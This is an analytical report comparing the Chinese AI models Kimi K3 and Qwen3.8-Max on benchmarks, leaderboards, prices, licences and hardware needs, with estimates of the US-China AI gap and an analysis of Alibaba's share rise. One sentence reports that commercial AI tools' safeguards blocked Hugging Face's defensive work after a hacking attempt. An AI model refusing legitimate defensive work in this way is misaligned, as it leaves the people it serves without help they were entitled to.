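Each layer has one shared expert and 512 others, from which the router picks ten for each token. If each expert consists of three tables, as in K3, the card's dimensions imply about 50 million parameters per expert. The ten chosen experts then hold about 46 billion parameters across all the layers, and the other 49 billion active parameters are used for every token. In K3, the chosen experts hold 49 billion, and 55 billion are used for every token.

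Alibaba published much less about training. It released no technical report and did not disclose the training data, but it described its reinforcement learning in the launch post, which Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reproduces in translation. Alibaba independently varied the length of the task (up to several days), the complexity of the files, and the program through which the model worked. Ten variants of each would give a thousand combinations, so Alibaba could produce many training environments without building each one by hand. A single reward system ran the code, graded both text and rendered pages against lists of criteria, and used agents to inspect results. Other software balanced the mix of tasks and difficulty in each training batch to make training more stable.

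### Alibaba's own benchmark tables

Alibaba compared the finished model with Fable 5 and Sol on 31 text tests and 55 tests with images, documents or video. This is a selection:

| Test | Qwen3.8-Max | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 86.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 67.7 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (programming) | 56.6 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
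| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 93.0 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 53.4 | 57.4 | 45.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.6 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 82.8 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| CountQA (counting objects in images) | 82.4 | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| AndroidWorld (operating a phone) | 85.3 | 88.8 | 77.6 |

The counts in the next table include every row in which Alibaba gives a score for both models. Where a row has two scores, the counts use the first one available for both models.

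| Group of tests | Qwen3.8-Max against Fable 5 | Qwen3.8-Max against Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 3 wins, 8 losses | 6 wins, 4 losses |
| Agentic | 1 win, 7 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |
| General | 3 wins, 2 ties, 2 losses | 4 wins, 1 tie, 5 losses |
| Images, documents and video | 36 wins, 14 losses | 46 wins, 9 losses |

On text, Qwen3.8-Max was clearly behind Fable 5 and about level with Sol. Against Sol it had 13 wins, a tie and 14 losses, but Alibaba wrote five of the text tests, and its model won four of those. Without them, it had 9 wins, a tie and 13 losses. So even Alibaba's own results don't show that its model was better than OpenAI's at text.

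With images, Qwen3.8-Max did better than Alibaba had claimed in July, since it usually beat Fable 5 too. But Fable 5 won nine of the 12 tests in which a model had to act on what it saw, for example by operating a phone or building a web page.

Some of Qwen3.8-Max's wins depend on the test settings. Alibaba lists Fable 5 at 84.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, although Moonshot had already raised that figure to 88.0 in its own table. Qwen3.8-Max beats the lower score but not the higher one. On WideSearch, a test of web research, it beat Fable 5 by 0.7 points, but it ran in Alibaba's own program while Fable 5 ran in Claude Code. Alibaba also warns that Fable 5's results may include answers from its fallback model.

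Nusca (2026), in *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?*, reported that Alibaba said its model edged out Kimi K3 on key benchmarks, but did not name them. Alibaba's tables have no column for K3, and the benchmarks they share with Moonshot's tables don't really support the claim. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, almost 11 points more than Qwen3.8-Max, and led by 1.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qwen3.8-Max led by 0.7 points on MMMU-Pro and 0.1 on Humanity's Last Exam.

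### The 16-day programming run

In Alibaba's best-known demonstration, Qwen3.8-Max built "oh-my-cli", a program for running AI agents, from scratch. Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026) and 于's *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布* (2026) both reported that it did so without human intervention. By July 30, after about 16 days, the project's public GitHub page listed 265 commits (saved sets of changes), 127 pull requests (proposals to add changes to the main version) and 151 issues (requests and bug reports).

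The model first set up a system for organising its own work. Each request became an issue, and an agent claimed it, wrote the code and ran the tests. If the tests passed, the change went into the main version, and if they failed, the issue went back for repair. The 16 days were therefore a series of fairly short jobs, about eight pull requests a day, and the model could look up its earlier work in the code and issues instead of relying on memory. Keeping the project going was still impressive, since mistakes tend to pile up as a program grows.

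The run is much weaker evidence that the program is any good. Some of the 265 commits may have repaired damage from earlier ones, and passing tests means little if the tests are poor. Alibaba chose to publicise this single run, and no rival model attempted the same job. The run must have started around July 14, before the preview, when Alibaba was still changing the model, so the finished version probably didn't do all the work. The code is public, so a programmer could inspect it.

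Two other demonstrations were less impressive than they sounded. For one, Alibaba's English announcement says the model "outperformed human participants" in a competition to infer customers' intentions from chats and screenshots. According to the launch post, it beat 458 of 526 teams within 24 hours, so 68 teams did at least as well.

In the other, the model spent about 125 hours reproducing a paper on choosing training data and then looking for a better method. It tried 18 ideas and improved the score by 2.7 points on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems worth 3.3 points each. If all 18 ideas were worthless and chance moved their scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of them would still look about 2.7 points better on average. Unless the model checked the winning idea on fresh problems, the gain may have been luck.

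### Arena's text, image and web boards

Arena added Qwen3.8-Max to three of its leaderboards on August 2 (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). It was the highest-ranked Chinese model for text. 0dev's *Qwen 3.8-Max Enters Top 5 in LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard* gives its text score.

| Board | Rank | Score | Models ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 5th | 1,496 | Fable 5 and three versions of Claude Opus |
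| Vision | 2nd | 1,301 | Fable 5 (1,315) |
| Front-end code | 4th | 1,667 | Claude Opus 5 (1,686), Kimi K3 (1,675) and one other |

The gaps were small. Qwen3.8-Max was 13 points behind Fable 5 on text, so it should win about 48% of their head-to-head votes. Sol had joined the text and vision boards on July 31 and ranked below Qwen3.8-Max on both, so voters did prefer Alibaba's model to OpenAI's.

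Qwen3.8-Max would not have been second on text even without Opus 5. Counting Opus 5 against Alibaba's July claim would be unfair, since that model reached Arena only on July 27. But Arena had added just two versions of it to the text board by August 2, so at least one of the three Opus versions ahead of Qwen3.8-Max was an older model.

Alibaba may have conceded too much to Fable 5 on front-end code. Qwen3.8-Max scored 1,667 in August, 36 points more than Fable 5 had scored in July. K3 was still slightly ahead of both.

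Newer models soon pushed Qwen3.8-Max down the text leaderboard. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Other Chinese AI Models Shine in Arena Rankings* (2026) listed it sixth on August 10, with 1,497 points. A week later it was eighth and K3 was twelfth, according to 0dev's *Anthropic Dominates Arena LLM Leaderboard as Chinese Models Maintain Strong Positions* (2026).

### Artificial Analysis and Surge AI

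The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Qwen3.8-Max scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ten points more than Qwen3.7-Max but one fewer than K3. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives 58 for Qwen3.8-Max, which it ranks fifth overall, and 60 for K3. The scores may differ because Artificial Analysis had revised the index in the meantime.

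The model did better on individual tests of office work. It came first, with 51.3%, on τ³-Banking, which simulates customers' requests to a bank. On GDPval-AA, it scored 1,739, ahead of K3 (1,685) and behind only Opus 5 and Fable 5 (1,743). The Decoder notes that it reached this score by taking 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for its predecessor.

Qwen3.8-Max was less reliable on factual questions than Qwen3.7-Max. It answered about 31% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, about the same share as Qwen3.7-Max, but its hallucination rate was 40%, up from 23%, which raised wrong answers from about 16% of all questions to 28%. In July, K3 had also answered about 28% wrongly, but it got 46% right.

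Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, compared Qwen3.8-Max and K3 on its Tuesday Work Index, a composite of workplace tests. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58.7 and K3 scored 56.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly ahead of both at 59.7, while Fable 5 scored 66.8 and Sol 66.7. On research mathematics, Qwen3.8-Max scored 15.2%, the same as Qwen3.7-Max. Expert graders rated its everyday answers lower than its predecessor's, at 990 compared with 1,052.

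Alibaba focused its new training on long practical tasks, and most of the gains were on those tasks. Its own tables also fit this pattern. The DeepSWE score rose from 21.6 for Qwen3.7-Max to 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, while the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose only from 92.4 to 92.6.

### Second only to Fable 5?

| Independent measure, August 2026 | Models ahead of Qwen3.8-Max | Does the claim hold? |
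| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena, vision | Fable 5 | Yes |
| GDPval-AA | Opus 5 and Fable 5 | Yes, apart from the newer Opus 5 |
| τ³-Banking | None | It did better than claimed |
| Arena, text | Fable 5 and three versions of Opus | No |
| Arena, front-end code | Opus 5, K3 and one other | No |
| Artificial Analysis index | Four models, including K3 | No |
| Tuesday Work Index | At least Fable 5, Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro | No |

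The broad measures mostly count against Alibaba's claim. The comparison with Sol is closer because Arena's voters preferred Qwen3.8-Max to Sol. But Sol scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, three points more than Qwen3.8-Max scored in August, and led by eight points on Surge AI's index.

These scores are for the final version. Alibaba kept changing the July preview, and nobody ran a comparable set of tests on it. Alibaba had promised that the final version would be stronger. If it was, the preview would have scored lower than these August results, so it was probably not second only to Fable 5 overall either. Alibaba did not repeat that phrase in its August announcement and cited the three Arena ranks instead.

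### The September update and later scores

Alibaba released a new version, qwen3.8-max-0902, on September 2. *Alibaba updates Qwen3.8 Max as Chinese AI rivals target workplace tools* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes it as an updated snapshot of the same model, for longer programming projects and work with several tools. Alibaba had given it more training in coding and office tasks. TechNode reported that its front-end score on Arena rose by 22 points to 1,691, which put it first. Its score was only five points higher than Opus 5's in August, so it would be expected to win 50.7% of the votes between them. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 joined the board within a day or so, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed on September 5.

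Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists the September version as proprietary, with no downloadable weights, so the open model was already a version behind Alibaba's best. On a newer, harder version of the index, the September model scored 34, below the median of 44 for models in its price range. It took 43.3 minutes per task, compared with a median of 11.7. Artificial Analysis now recommends its successor, Qwen4 Max.

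ApXML's later listing, *Qwen3.8 Max*, lists the model at 24th on Arena's text leaderboard, with a score of 1,484. The model had dropped 19 places since August, although its rating had fallen by only 12 points.

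## Were the models free, and had they ended the US lead?

Anyone could eventually download Kimi K3 and most of Qwen3.8-Max for free, but few people own a computer that can run them. Neither model had caught up with the best American ones, and the most convincing estimates from July put K3 about four to six months behind.

### How the press presented the two models

On July 16, Axios wrote that China "appears to be rapidly erasing" America's lead. On July 17, it published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On July 18, it wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the lead was "all but erased".

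The July 17 article appeared two days before Alibaba's preview, so of the two models, it considered only K3. Its main evidence was K3's first place on Arena's front-end board and its position ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on the text board, at a 40% lower price. It also cited an April estimate by the US government's AI testing centre that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. This evidence doesn't show that K3 had caught up with Fable 5 in general. Opus 4.8 was already Anthropic's second-best public model, and the April estimate was about another company. The article also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models on the way that could restore some of the US lead.

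Mowshowitz quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who replied "No it didn't" to the headline. Mowshowitz also complains that people repeatedly conclude the American lead is gone after a Chinese company releases a model and someone cites an impressive benchmark.

The *South China Morning Post* made nearly as strong a claim as Axios. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) put the gap at "a matter of weeks". Flanders-China's newsletter version of the story, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, cites K3's third place on the Artificial Analysis index and "China has caught up in frontier AI", a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

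Other outlets were more careful. Reuters wrote that, according to Moonshot, K3's performance was "approaching" that of Fable. Scientific American concluded that Moonshot's benchmarks put K3 among the strongest systems but didn't show that it had surpassed the leading American systems. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put China "just a few months" behind. On Qwen, SiliconANGLE pointed out that no independent leaderboard had scored the new model and that its predecessor was well down Arena's list.

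Duncan wrote in the *Washington Post* article *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that both models would soon be "freely available to anyone with powerful enough computers to run them", but that experts still saw an American lead in raw capability. Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, described Chinese firms more loosely as "launching their models for free".

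China's state news agency, Xinhua, also paired the two models in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), presenting them as affordable tools for poorer countries and as a challenge to a Western "oligopoly". But it accurately reported that K3 ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a weaker claim than Axios had made.

### What it cost to use K3

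On July 19, neither company had published its model's weights yet. People could try K3 for free on Moonshot's website, if they could get through, but heavy use required a subscription or the API.

K3 was much cheaper than Fable 5 but expensive for a Chinese model. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Gordon put the price of a million output tokens at $50 for Fable 5, $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. One developer whom Mowshowitz quotes had expected a price closer to Kimi K2.6's and hoped to pay less than $2 for input. Moonshot's subscriptions ran from $19 to $199 a month, almost the same range as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

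Token prices can mislead, because a model that writes twice as many tokens costs twice as much at the same price. Artificial Analysis therefore also calculates what a model costs per task on its Intelligence Index. These were its figures in July:

| Model | Index score | Average cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 |
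| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 |

K3 cost about a third as much as Fable 5 but only 10% less than Sol, which scored two points higher. Grok 4.5, a closed American model, came within three points of K3 for a third of K3's cost. Fortune ran an Associated Press story under a headline that began *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* and described K3 as "just as good and half the price" (O'Brien, 2026). That description was about right compared with Opus 4.8, but wrong compared with Fable 5 or Sol.

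The saving could disappear on long assignments. Artificial Analysis reported on July 21 that K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 on AA-Briefcase, a test of realistic office work. K3 also cost more than Fable 5 on Lech Mazur's word puzzles.

In August, Alibaba charged $2 for input and $6 for output on Qwen3.8-Max, with the output price 60% lower than K3's. But according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the model wrote so much that it cost $1.13 per index task, compared with $0.86 for K3 on the same version of the index.

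### The licences

The Kimi K3 License lets anyone use, modify and sell copies of the model without paying a fee, subject to two main conditions. The more important one applies to companies that sell access to language models and let customers control the inputs or the training data, as cloud companies do through an API. If such a company and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 months, from K3 or any other source, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially.

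The other condition requires a product to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Neither condition applies to internal use, so a large bank could run K3 for its own staff without owing Moonshot anything.

Willison points out that Kimi K2's licence had only the rule about displaying the name. He credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source" in its materials. The blog Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

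Alibaba wrote a similar licence for Qwen3.8-Max. It had released many of its smaller models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions, and it did so again in August with a model of 27 billion parameters, as eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reported. For the large model, Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describe these terms:

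| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses that may need a separate agreement | Sellers of access to models | Sellers of access to models, and of coding or work assistants |
| Annual revenue above which they need one | $20 million | $50 million |
| Products that must display the model's name | Over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The same |

Alibaba's threshold is higher, but it applies to more kinds of business. A company that takes in $60 million a year selling a coding assistant would have to negotiate with Alibaba to build it on Qwen3.8-Max. It could use K3 without asking, because Moonshot's licence exempts finished products with the model built in, and its revenue of $5 million a month is too low to trigger the rule about the name.

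Both licences restrict the companies best placed to undercut the developers' own API prices. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven providers offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and Willison found that most charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot. They may have had to share revenue with Moonshot, or K3 may have been too expensive to run for them to charge much less. The providers' agreements with Moonshot aren't public, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

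### The hardware needed to run K3

The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes. Spread over 2.78 trillion parameters, that is

1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte / (2.78 × 10¹² parameters) ≈ 4.5 bits per parameter

At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for unrounded models, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. Even its compact form is far too large for an ordinary computer. Just holding the compact form's parameters would take 20 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, or six of the newer B300s, which have up to 288 gigabytes each.

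Manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight, and Hugging Face's page for Dell customers lists K3 as compatible with a Dell server that uses B300s. Eight B300s hold up to 2.3 terabytes, which leaves about 700 gigabytes for conversations. A million-token conversation takes 28 gigabytes, so the server has room for about 25 at once, and somewhat fewer in practice because the software also needs memory.

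If a server like this costs $450,000, that money would buy 30 billion output tokens from Moonshot, more than 200 times what Artificial Analysis needed to run K3 through its full index. A company would have to use K3 very heavily to save money by running it on its own server, even before paying for electricity and staff.

A model can run with less memory if the software leaves most of the parameters on disk and loads experts only when the router selects them, but this is much slower. Willison (2026) reported in March that someone had run the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, at about 1.7 tokens per second. At that speed, the 120,000 tokens K3 generated for an average AA-Briefcase assignment would take almost 20 hours. K3 would probably be even slower, since it uses about three times as many parameters per token as Kimi K2.

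So the models were free to obtain but expensive to use. For many organisations, the main benefit was control. Duncan reports that the AI company Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI tools to defend itself after a hacking attempt in July, but turned to a Chinese model when the tools' safeguards blocked the work. Governments abroad had also just seen Washington cut off their citizens' access to Fable 5, which it could not do with a downloaded model. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Gordon that Washington's decision had "really backfired".

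### Estimates of the gap

The usual way to measure the gap is to find the American model that a Chinese model matches and count the months between their releases. For example, scaling01 estimated that K3 was level with Claude Opus 4.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so by that estimate K3 was about five months behind. But the uncertainty range reached up to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, so the index alone can't rule out a gap of weeks.

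| Source | Gap | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shen | "A matter of weeks" | Reported views of analysts |
| Lambert | 3 to 5 months, down from 6 to 9 | Moonshot's release materials and outside rankings |
| Mowshowitz | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Capabilities index, users' reports and a discount for benchmark tuning |
| Ryan Greenblatt, cited by Mowshowitz | About 8 months | Quality of the first stage of training |
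| UK AI Security Institute, before K3 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 | 70 tests of narrow hacking skills |

Lambert introduces his range with "say" and shows no calculation, so it seems to be an informed guess. Mowshowitz is also guessing, but he explains more of his reasoning. He takes K3's place on the capabilities index to mean a six-month gap. He thinks K3 was further behind the frontier in pretraining, the first stage of training, and closer in the later stages, partly because Moonshot had learned from Claude's outputs.

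Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to assess K3's pretraining separately. According to Mowshowitz, he used "forward pass math", which tests how well a model does mathematics without writing out its reasoning, so it can't make up for weak pretraining by thinking for longer. Greenblatt put K3 about halfway between Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The midpoint of those dates is August 2025, 11 months before K3, but he credited K3 with some other advantages and estimated a lag of eight months. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's estimate of six months for the whole model.

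The British figures have the clearest method, though they cover one field and older Chinese models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that GLM-5.2 performed closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The institute also ran longer simulated attacks that require many steps in a row. On one of these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap was larger on this longer task, and many users reported the same pattern with K3.

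Analysts can also fit a trend line to each country's past scores and measure the time between the lines. scaling01 used this method alongside direct comparison, but warned that the result depends on the type of line and can hide a sudden change of pace. A trend line would therefore have partly hidden a real leap by K3.

All these figures average very different abilities, from building web pages to hard mathematics. Four to six months seems the best estimate for K3 as a whole. "Weeks" is defensible only if the popular rankings are given much more weight than the harder tests.

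### Models that the public could not use

Release dates leave out the time that a company keeps a finished model to itself. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum discussion from before K3, raised its estimate of the gap from about two months to about six after accounting for this time. Kimi K2.6 came out in April and narrowly beat Opus 4.6, released in February, on the Artificial Analysis index, which suggests the two-month gap. But Anthropic reportedly already had Mythos, a much stronger model, in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it.

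The same choice changes the answer for K3, which was still behind both Fable 5 and Claude Mythos Preview when it came out on July 16:

| Starting point | Minimum gap |
| --- | --- |
| Public release of Fable 5 on June 9 | 37 days |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7 | 100 days |
| Anthropic's reported internal use of Mythos in February | About 5 months |

These are minimums, because K3 had not yet matched either model. The table probably explains much of the disagreement in the press. A customer choosing a model in July could ignore Mythos, since Anthropic wouldn't sell it to the public, but a government that wanted to know which country could build the most capable systems had to consider it. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, told Duncan that a Chinese open-weight model would match Mythos by the end of the year, up to nine months after Anthropic announced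 it.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Mowshowitz observes that China looks one day further behind every day until its next release, and then suddenly seems to catch up, so the gap looks smallest in the week of a Chinese launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was on Arena's leaderboards 11 days after K3 came out.

### The comparison with DeepSeek R1

Many people compared the reaction to K3 with the reaction to DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. R1 wiped $1 trillion off American markets, according to The Economist's *China is having another AI moment* (2026). The response to K3 was milder. Mowshowitz reports that Google's shares fell 4.4% on the day, SpaceX's 3.1% and Nvidia's a little over 2%.

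People disagreed similarly about how close R1 was to the best US models. A Stanford report quoted by Futurism found that R1 "briefly matched the top US model" in February 2025, while Mowshowitz thinks DeepSeek was roughly eight months behind overall. By the same Stanford measure, the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026.

Mowshowitz attributes the panic over R1 largely to circumstances. People compared the $6 million that DeepSeek reported for computing with the entire budgets of American companies. DeepSeek's app was free and showed the model's reasoning, which most people had never seen. R1 came out just before a series of American releases, and within two weeks it was clear that the American companies were still ahead.

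K3 had fewer of these advantages. It was fairly expensive, many people couldn't get an answer from it, and it had no comparable story about a tiny training budget. The timing was similar, though, as Opus 5 followed soon after.

Lambert thinks the more important difference is that DeepSeek adopted a new method, reasoning, before many American companies did, while Moonshot got close to the frontier with known methods. That makes Moonshot's result harder to dismiss as lucky timing. But Ethan Mollick thought K3 was roughly where he would have expected a Chinese model to be by then, and its preliminary score on the capabilities index was exactly on the Chinese trend line. Both points can be right, because K3 continued a trend that was already fast.

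By 2026, Chinese models also had many more American customers than when R1 came out. In *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, Chan and O'Brien (2026) report that Mozilla's chief technology officer switched to K3 for much of his daily work within days of its launch. In one week of July, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that American firms used through OpenRouter, according to Gordon. Their share of the whole market was probably much lower, because OpenRouter's figures mainly reflect what developers choose when they can switch easily, and large companies often buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, the growth in American customers was the stronger part of Axios' argument, since K3 could take business from American companies without being the best model.

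### The position in autumn 2026

The next Chinese releases did not overtake the American leaders. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released on August 14, scored 60 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, the same as K3. Around September, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* listed scores of 51 for Opus 5 and 44 for K3 on a newer, harder version of the index.

K3's three-point deficit in July can't be compared with its September deficit because the index had changed. Sol is a better reference point because it was in both comparisons, leading K3 by two points in July and three in September. K3 had kept its place relative to the American models of early summer, while Anthropic had moved ahead with a new model.

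K3's price advantage had also shrunk. It cost $2.00 per task at maximum effort on the newer index, while Opus 5 cost $1.10 at low effort, where it does less reasoning.

Both countries had newer models by then or soon after, including Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Opus 5 and K3, which were seven points apart, were both July models, so the gap between the countries' best models in November may have been larger or smaller.

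## Why did Alibaba's shares rise on July 20?

Alibaba's shares rose 3.7% in Hong Kong and a little over 4% in New York on Monday, July 20, 2026, the first trading day after the company previewed Qwen3.8-Max. Most of the gain matched a general rise in large Chinese internet shares. The preview is the most likely reason Alibaba did slightly better than similar companies. Some reports also credited news about Apple, but that news was already five days old.

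### The day's prices

Alibaba's shares trade in Hong Kong and New York. News of the preview came out on Sunday evening in Hong Kong, so investors there could act on it first. The shares opened about 3% higher. By 1:10 p.m. they were up 5.2% at HK$118.4, according to *異動股丨阿里升半成 推旗艦模型Qwen3.8 Max預覽版*, a report in the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (信報). They lost part of the gain in the afternoon and closed up 3.7%, according to *港股收评* (2026), a market report on the Chinese financial site 中金在线.

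In New York, the shares were up 3.97% at $119.53 in premarket trading, when volume is usually small, according to Webull's *Why Is Alibaba Stock Gaining Monday?*. Quartz reports a rise of as much as 5.4% that day without naming the exchange, but the figure is probably for New York because Hong Kong's peak was higher. The shares closed up more than 4% in New York, according to 中金在线's *全球市场* (2026). Raghunath's *Alibaba Stock Jumps After Company Previews Powerful New AI Model* (2026) gives a price of about $120.

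| | Hong Kong | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close on Friday, July 17 | HK$112.6 | $114.97 |
| Early report on July 20 | HK$118.4 (+5.2%) | $119.53 (+3.97%) |
| Highest reported | HK$118.9 (+5.6%) | About $121 (+5.4%) |
| Close on July 20 | About HK$116.8 (+3.7%) | About $120 (just over 4%) |

Friday's prices are calculated from Monday's percentage changes. In New York, for example, $119.53 / 1.0397 = $114.97. The Hong Kong close is calculated the same way from Tuesday's trading.

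### How much of the rise was the market's?

Most of Alibaba's premarket gain had already happened in Hong Kong, so the American market is the wrong comparison for judging how strongly the shares responded to news about the company. The gain was 3.3 percentage points larger than that morning's 0.68% rise in Nasdaq futures, which show where traders expect the technology-heavy American index to open.

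One Alibaba share in New York stands for eight in Hong Kong, and investors can convert one kind into the other. The two prices therefore can't stay far apart for long, or traders would buy in the cheaper city and sell in the dearer one. The matching New York price is

8 × Hong Kong price / Hong Kong dollars per US dollar

Hong Kong keeps its currency between 7.75 and 7.85 to the US dollar, so the early-afternoon price of HK$118.4 implied a New York price of about $121 or $122, and the close of HK$116.8 implied $119.0 to $120.6. Hong Kong closes at 4 p.m., which in summer is 4 a.m. in New York, when premarket trading begins. The premarket price of $119.53 was within the range implied by the Hong Kong close, so the New York shares had only caught up with the Hong Kong price. They ended the day at about the same level.

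The rise to explain is therefore the one in Hong Kong, where nearly everything went up. Now財經台's *【港股收市】恒指飆580點 重上25000關 智譜大冧近20%* attributes the general rally to a meeting China's securities regulator held on market stability and to state-backed investors buying shares in state companies. The market was also recovering from a sharp fall on Friday.

The Hang Seng index, the main measure of Hong Kong shares, gained 2.36%. Alibaba's lead over it changed a good deal during the day:

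| July 20 in Hong Kong | Alibaba | Hang Seng index | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | +3% | +1.1% | 1.9 |
| Midday | +5% | +2.1% | 2.9 |
| Close | +3.7% | +2.4% | 1.3 |

Alibaba closed only 0.9 percentage points ahead of the Hang Seng Tech index, which rose 2.79%. Its lead at midday had been more than twice as large. Tencent gained 3.5%, and NetEase and the video company Kuaishou each gained more than 4%, though none of the three announced a new flagship model that weekend.

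Even 0.9 points may be too much to credit to company news. Some shares habitually move more than the market, and analysts allow for this with a multiplier called beta:

excess return = share's return − beta × market's return

If Alibaba usually moves as much as the technology index (a beta of 1), its excess return was 3.7 − 2.79, or about 0.9 percentage points. If it usually moves 1.3 times as much, the excess was 3.7 − 1.3 × 2.79, or less than 0.1 percentage points. The 1.3 is an illustration, but it's not extreme for a technology share.

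In New York, Alibaba again rose about one percentage point more than Tencent and the online retailer JD.com, which both gained more than 3%. Its lead over the Nasdaq Golden Dragon China index, which tracks Chinese companies listed in the United States, was larger because falling electric-car makers held the index to a 0.9% gain.

### The preview and Apple Intelligence

Webull's article, apparently written by the financial news service Benzinga, mentions two pieces of company news: the preview and Beijing's approval of Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI features for its phones and computers. In China, those features will use Alibaba's technology. The article attributes the approval news to a Bloomberg report "on Sunday", which would put both events on the same weekend.

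If both had been new on Monday, we could not tell from the day's price change how much each contributed. An excess return of one percentage point might mean half a point from each, or a two-point gain from one and a one-point loss from the other.

But the approval had been public since Wednesday, July 15, when China's internet regulator published it in a list of seven AI services for phones, according to the July 16 edition of 中金在线's *港股收评* (2026). TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026) reported Alibaba's part in it the same day. Bloomberg may well have run another story on Sunday, but investors had already had three trading days to react.

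Alibaba's shares had already risen on the Apple news. Half an hour after New York opened on Wednesday, July 15, they were up 7.13% at $120.33, as 每日经济新闻's *阿里巴巴美股股价涨幅扩大至7%* (2026) reported. In Hong Kong they rose 3.09% the next day, to their highest price in over a month. By Friday's New York close, at $114.97, they had lost two thirds of Wednesday's early gain in New York. Monday's rise, to a close of about $120, only brought them back to around the price they had first reached on the Apple news.

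Raghunath thinks the Apple partnership "likely explains the sharper premarket pop", because it gives Alibaba a way to reach customers in one of the world's largest phone markets. That is a good explanation for the rise on Wednesday but a weaker one for the rise on Monday, when the New York price was following a rise in Hong Kong that other internet companies shared.

Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reported that Apple would work with both Baidu and Alibaba. If investors had still been responding to the approval on Monday, Baidu should have benefited too. Its shares rose 2.54% in Hong Kong, slightly less than the technology index. Baidu's part in the project may be smaller, so this rough comparison doesn't rule out the approval as a cause of Alibaba's rise, but it points towards the preview.

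Apple still had work to do after the approval. *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration* (Li, 2026) describes the approval as a regulatory milestone that brought a long-delayed launch closer. Further news about the launch could have moved Alibaba's shares again, but the reports from that Monday mention only the approval.

Alibaba's stake in Moonshot could also have helped, but the effect was probably small. Alibaba was worth roughly $285 billion that Monday, based on about 19 billion ordinary shares. If it still owned 36% of Moonshot, the startup's value would have had to rise by almost $8 billion, about a quarter of its $30 billion valuation, to add 1% to Alibaba's.

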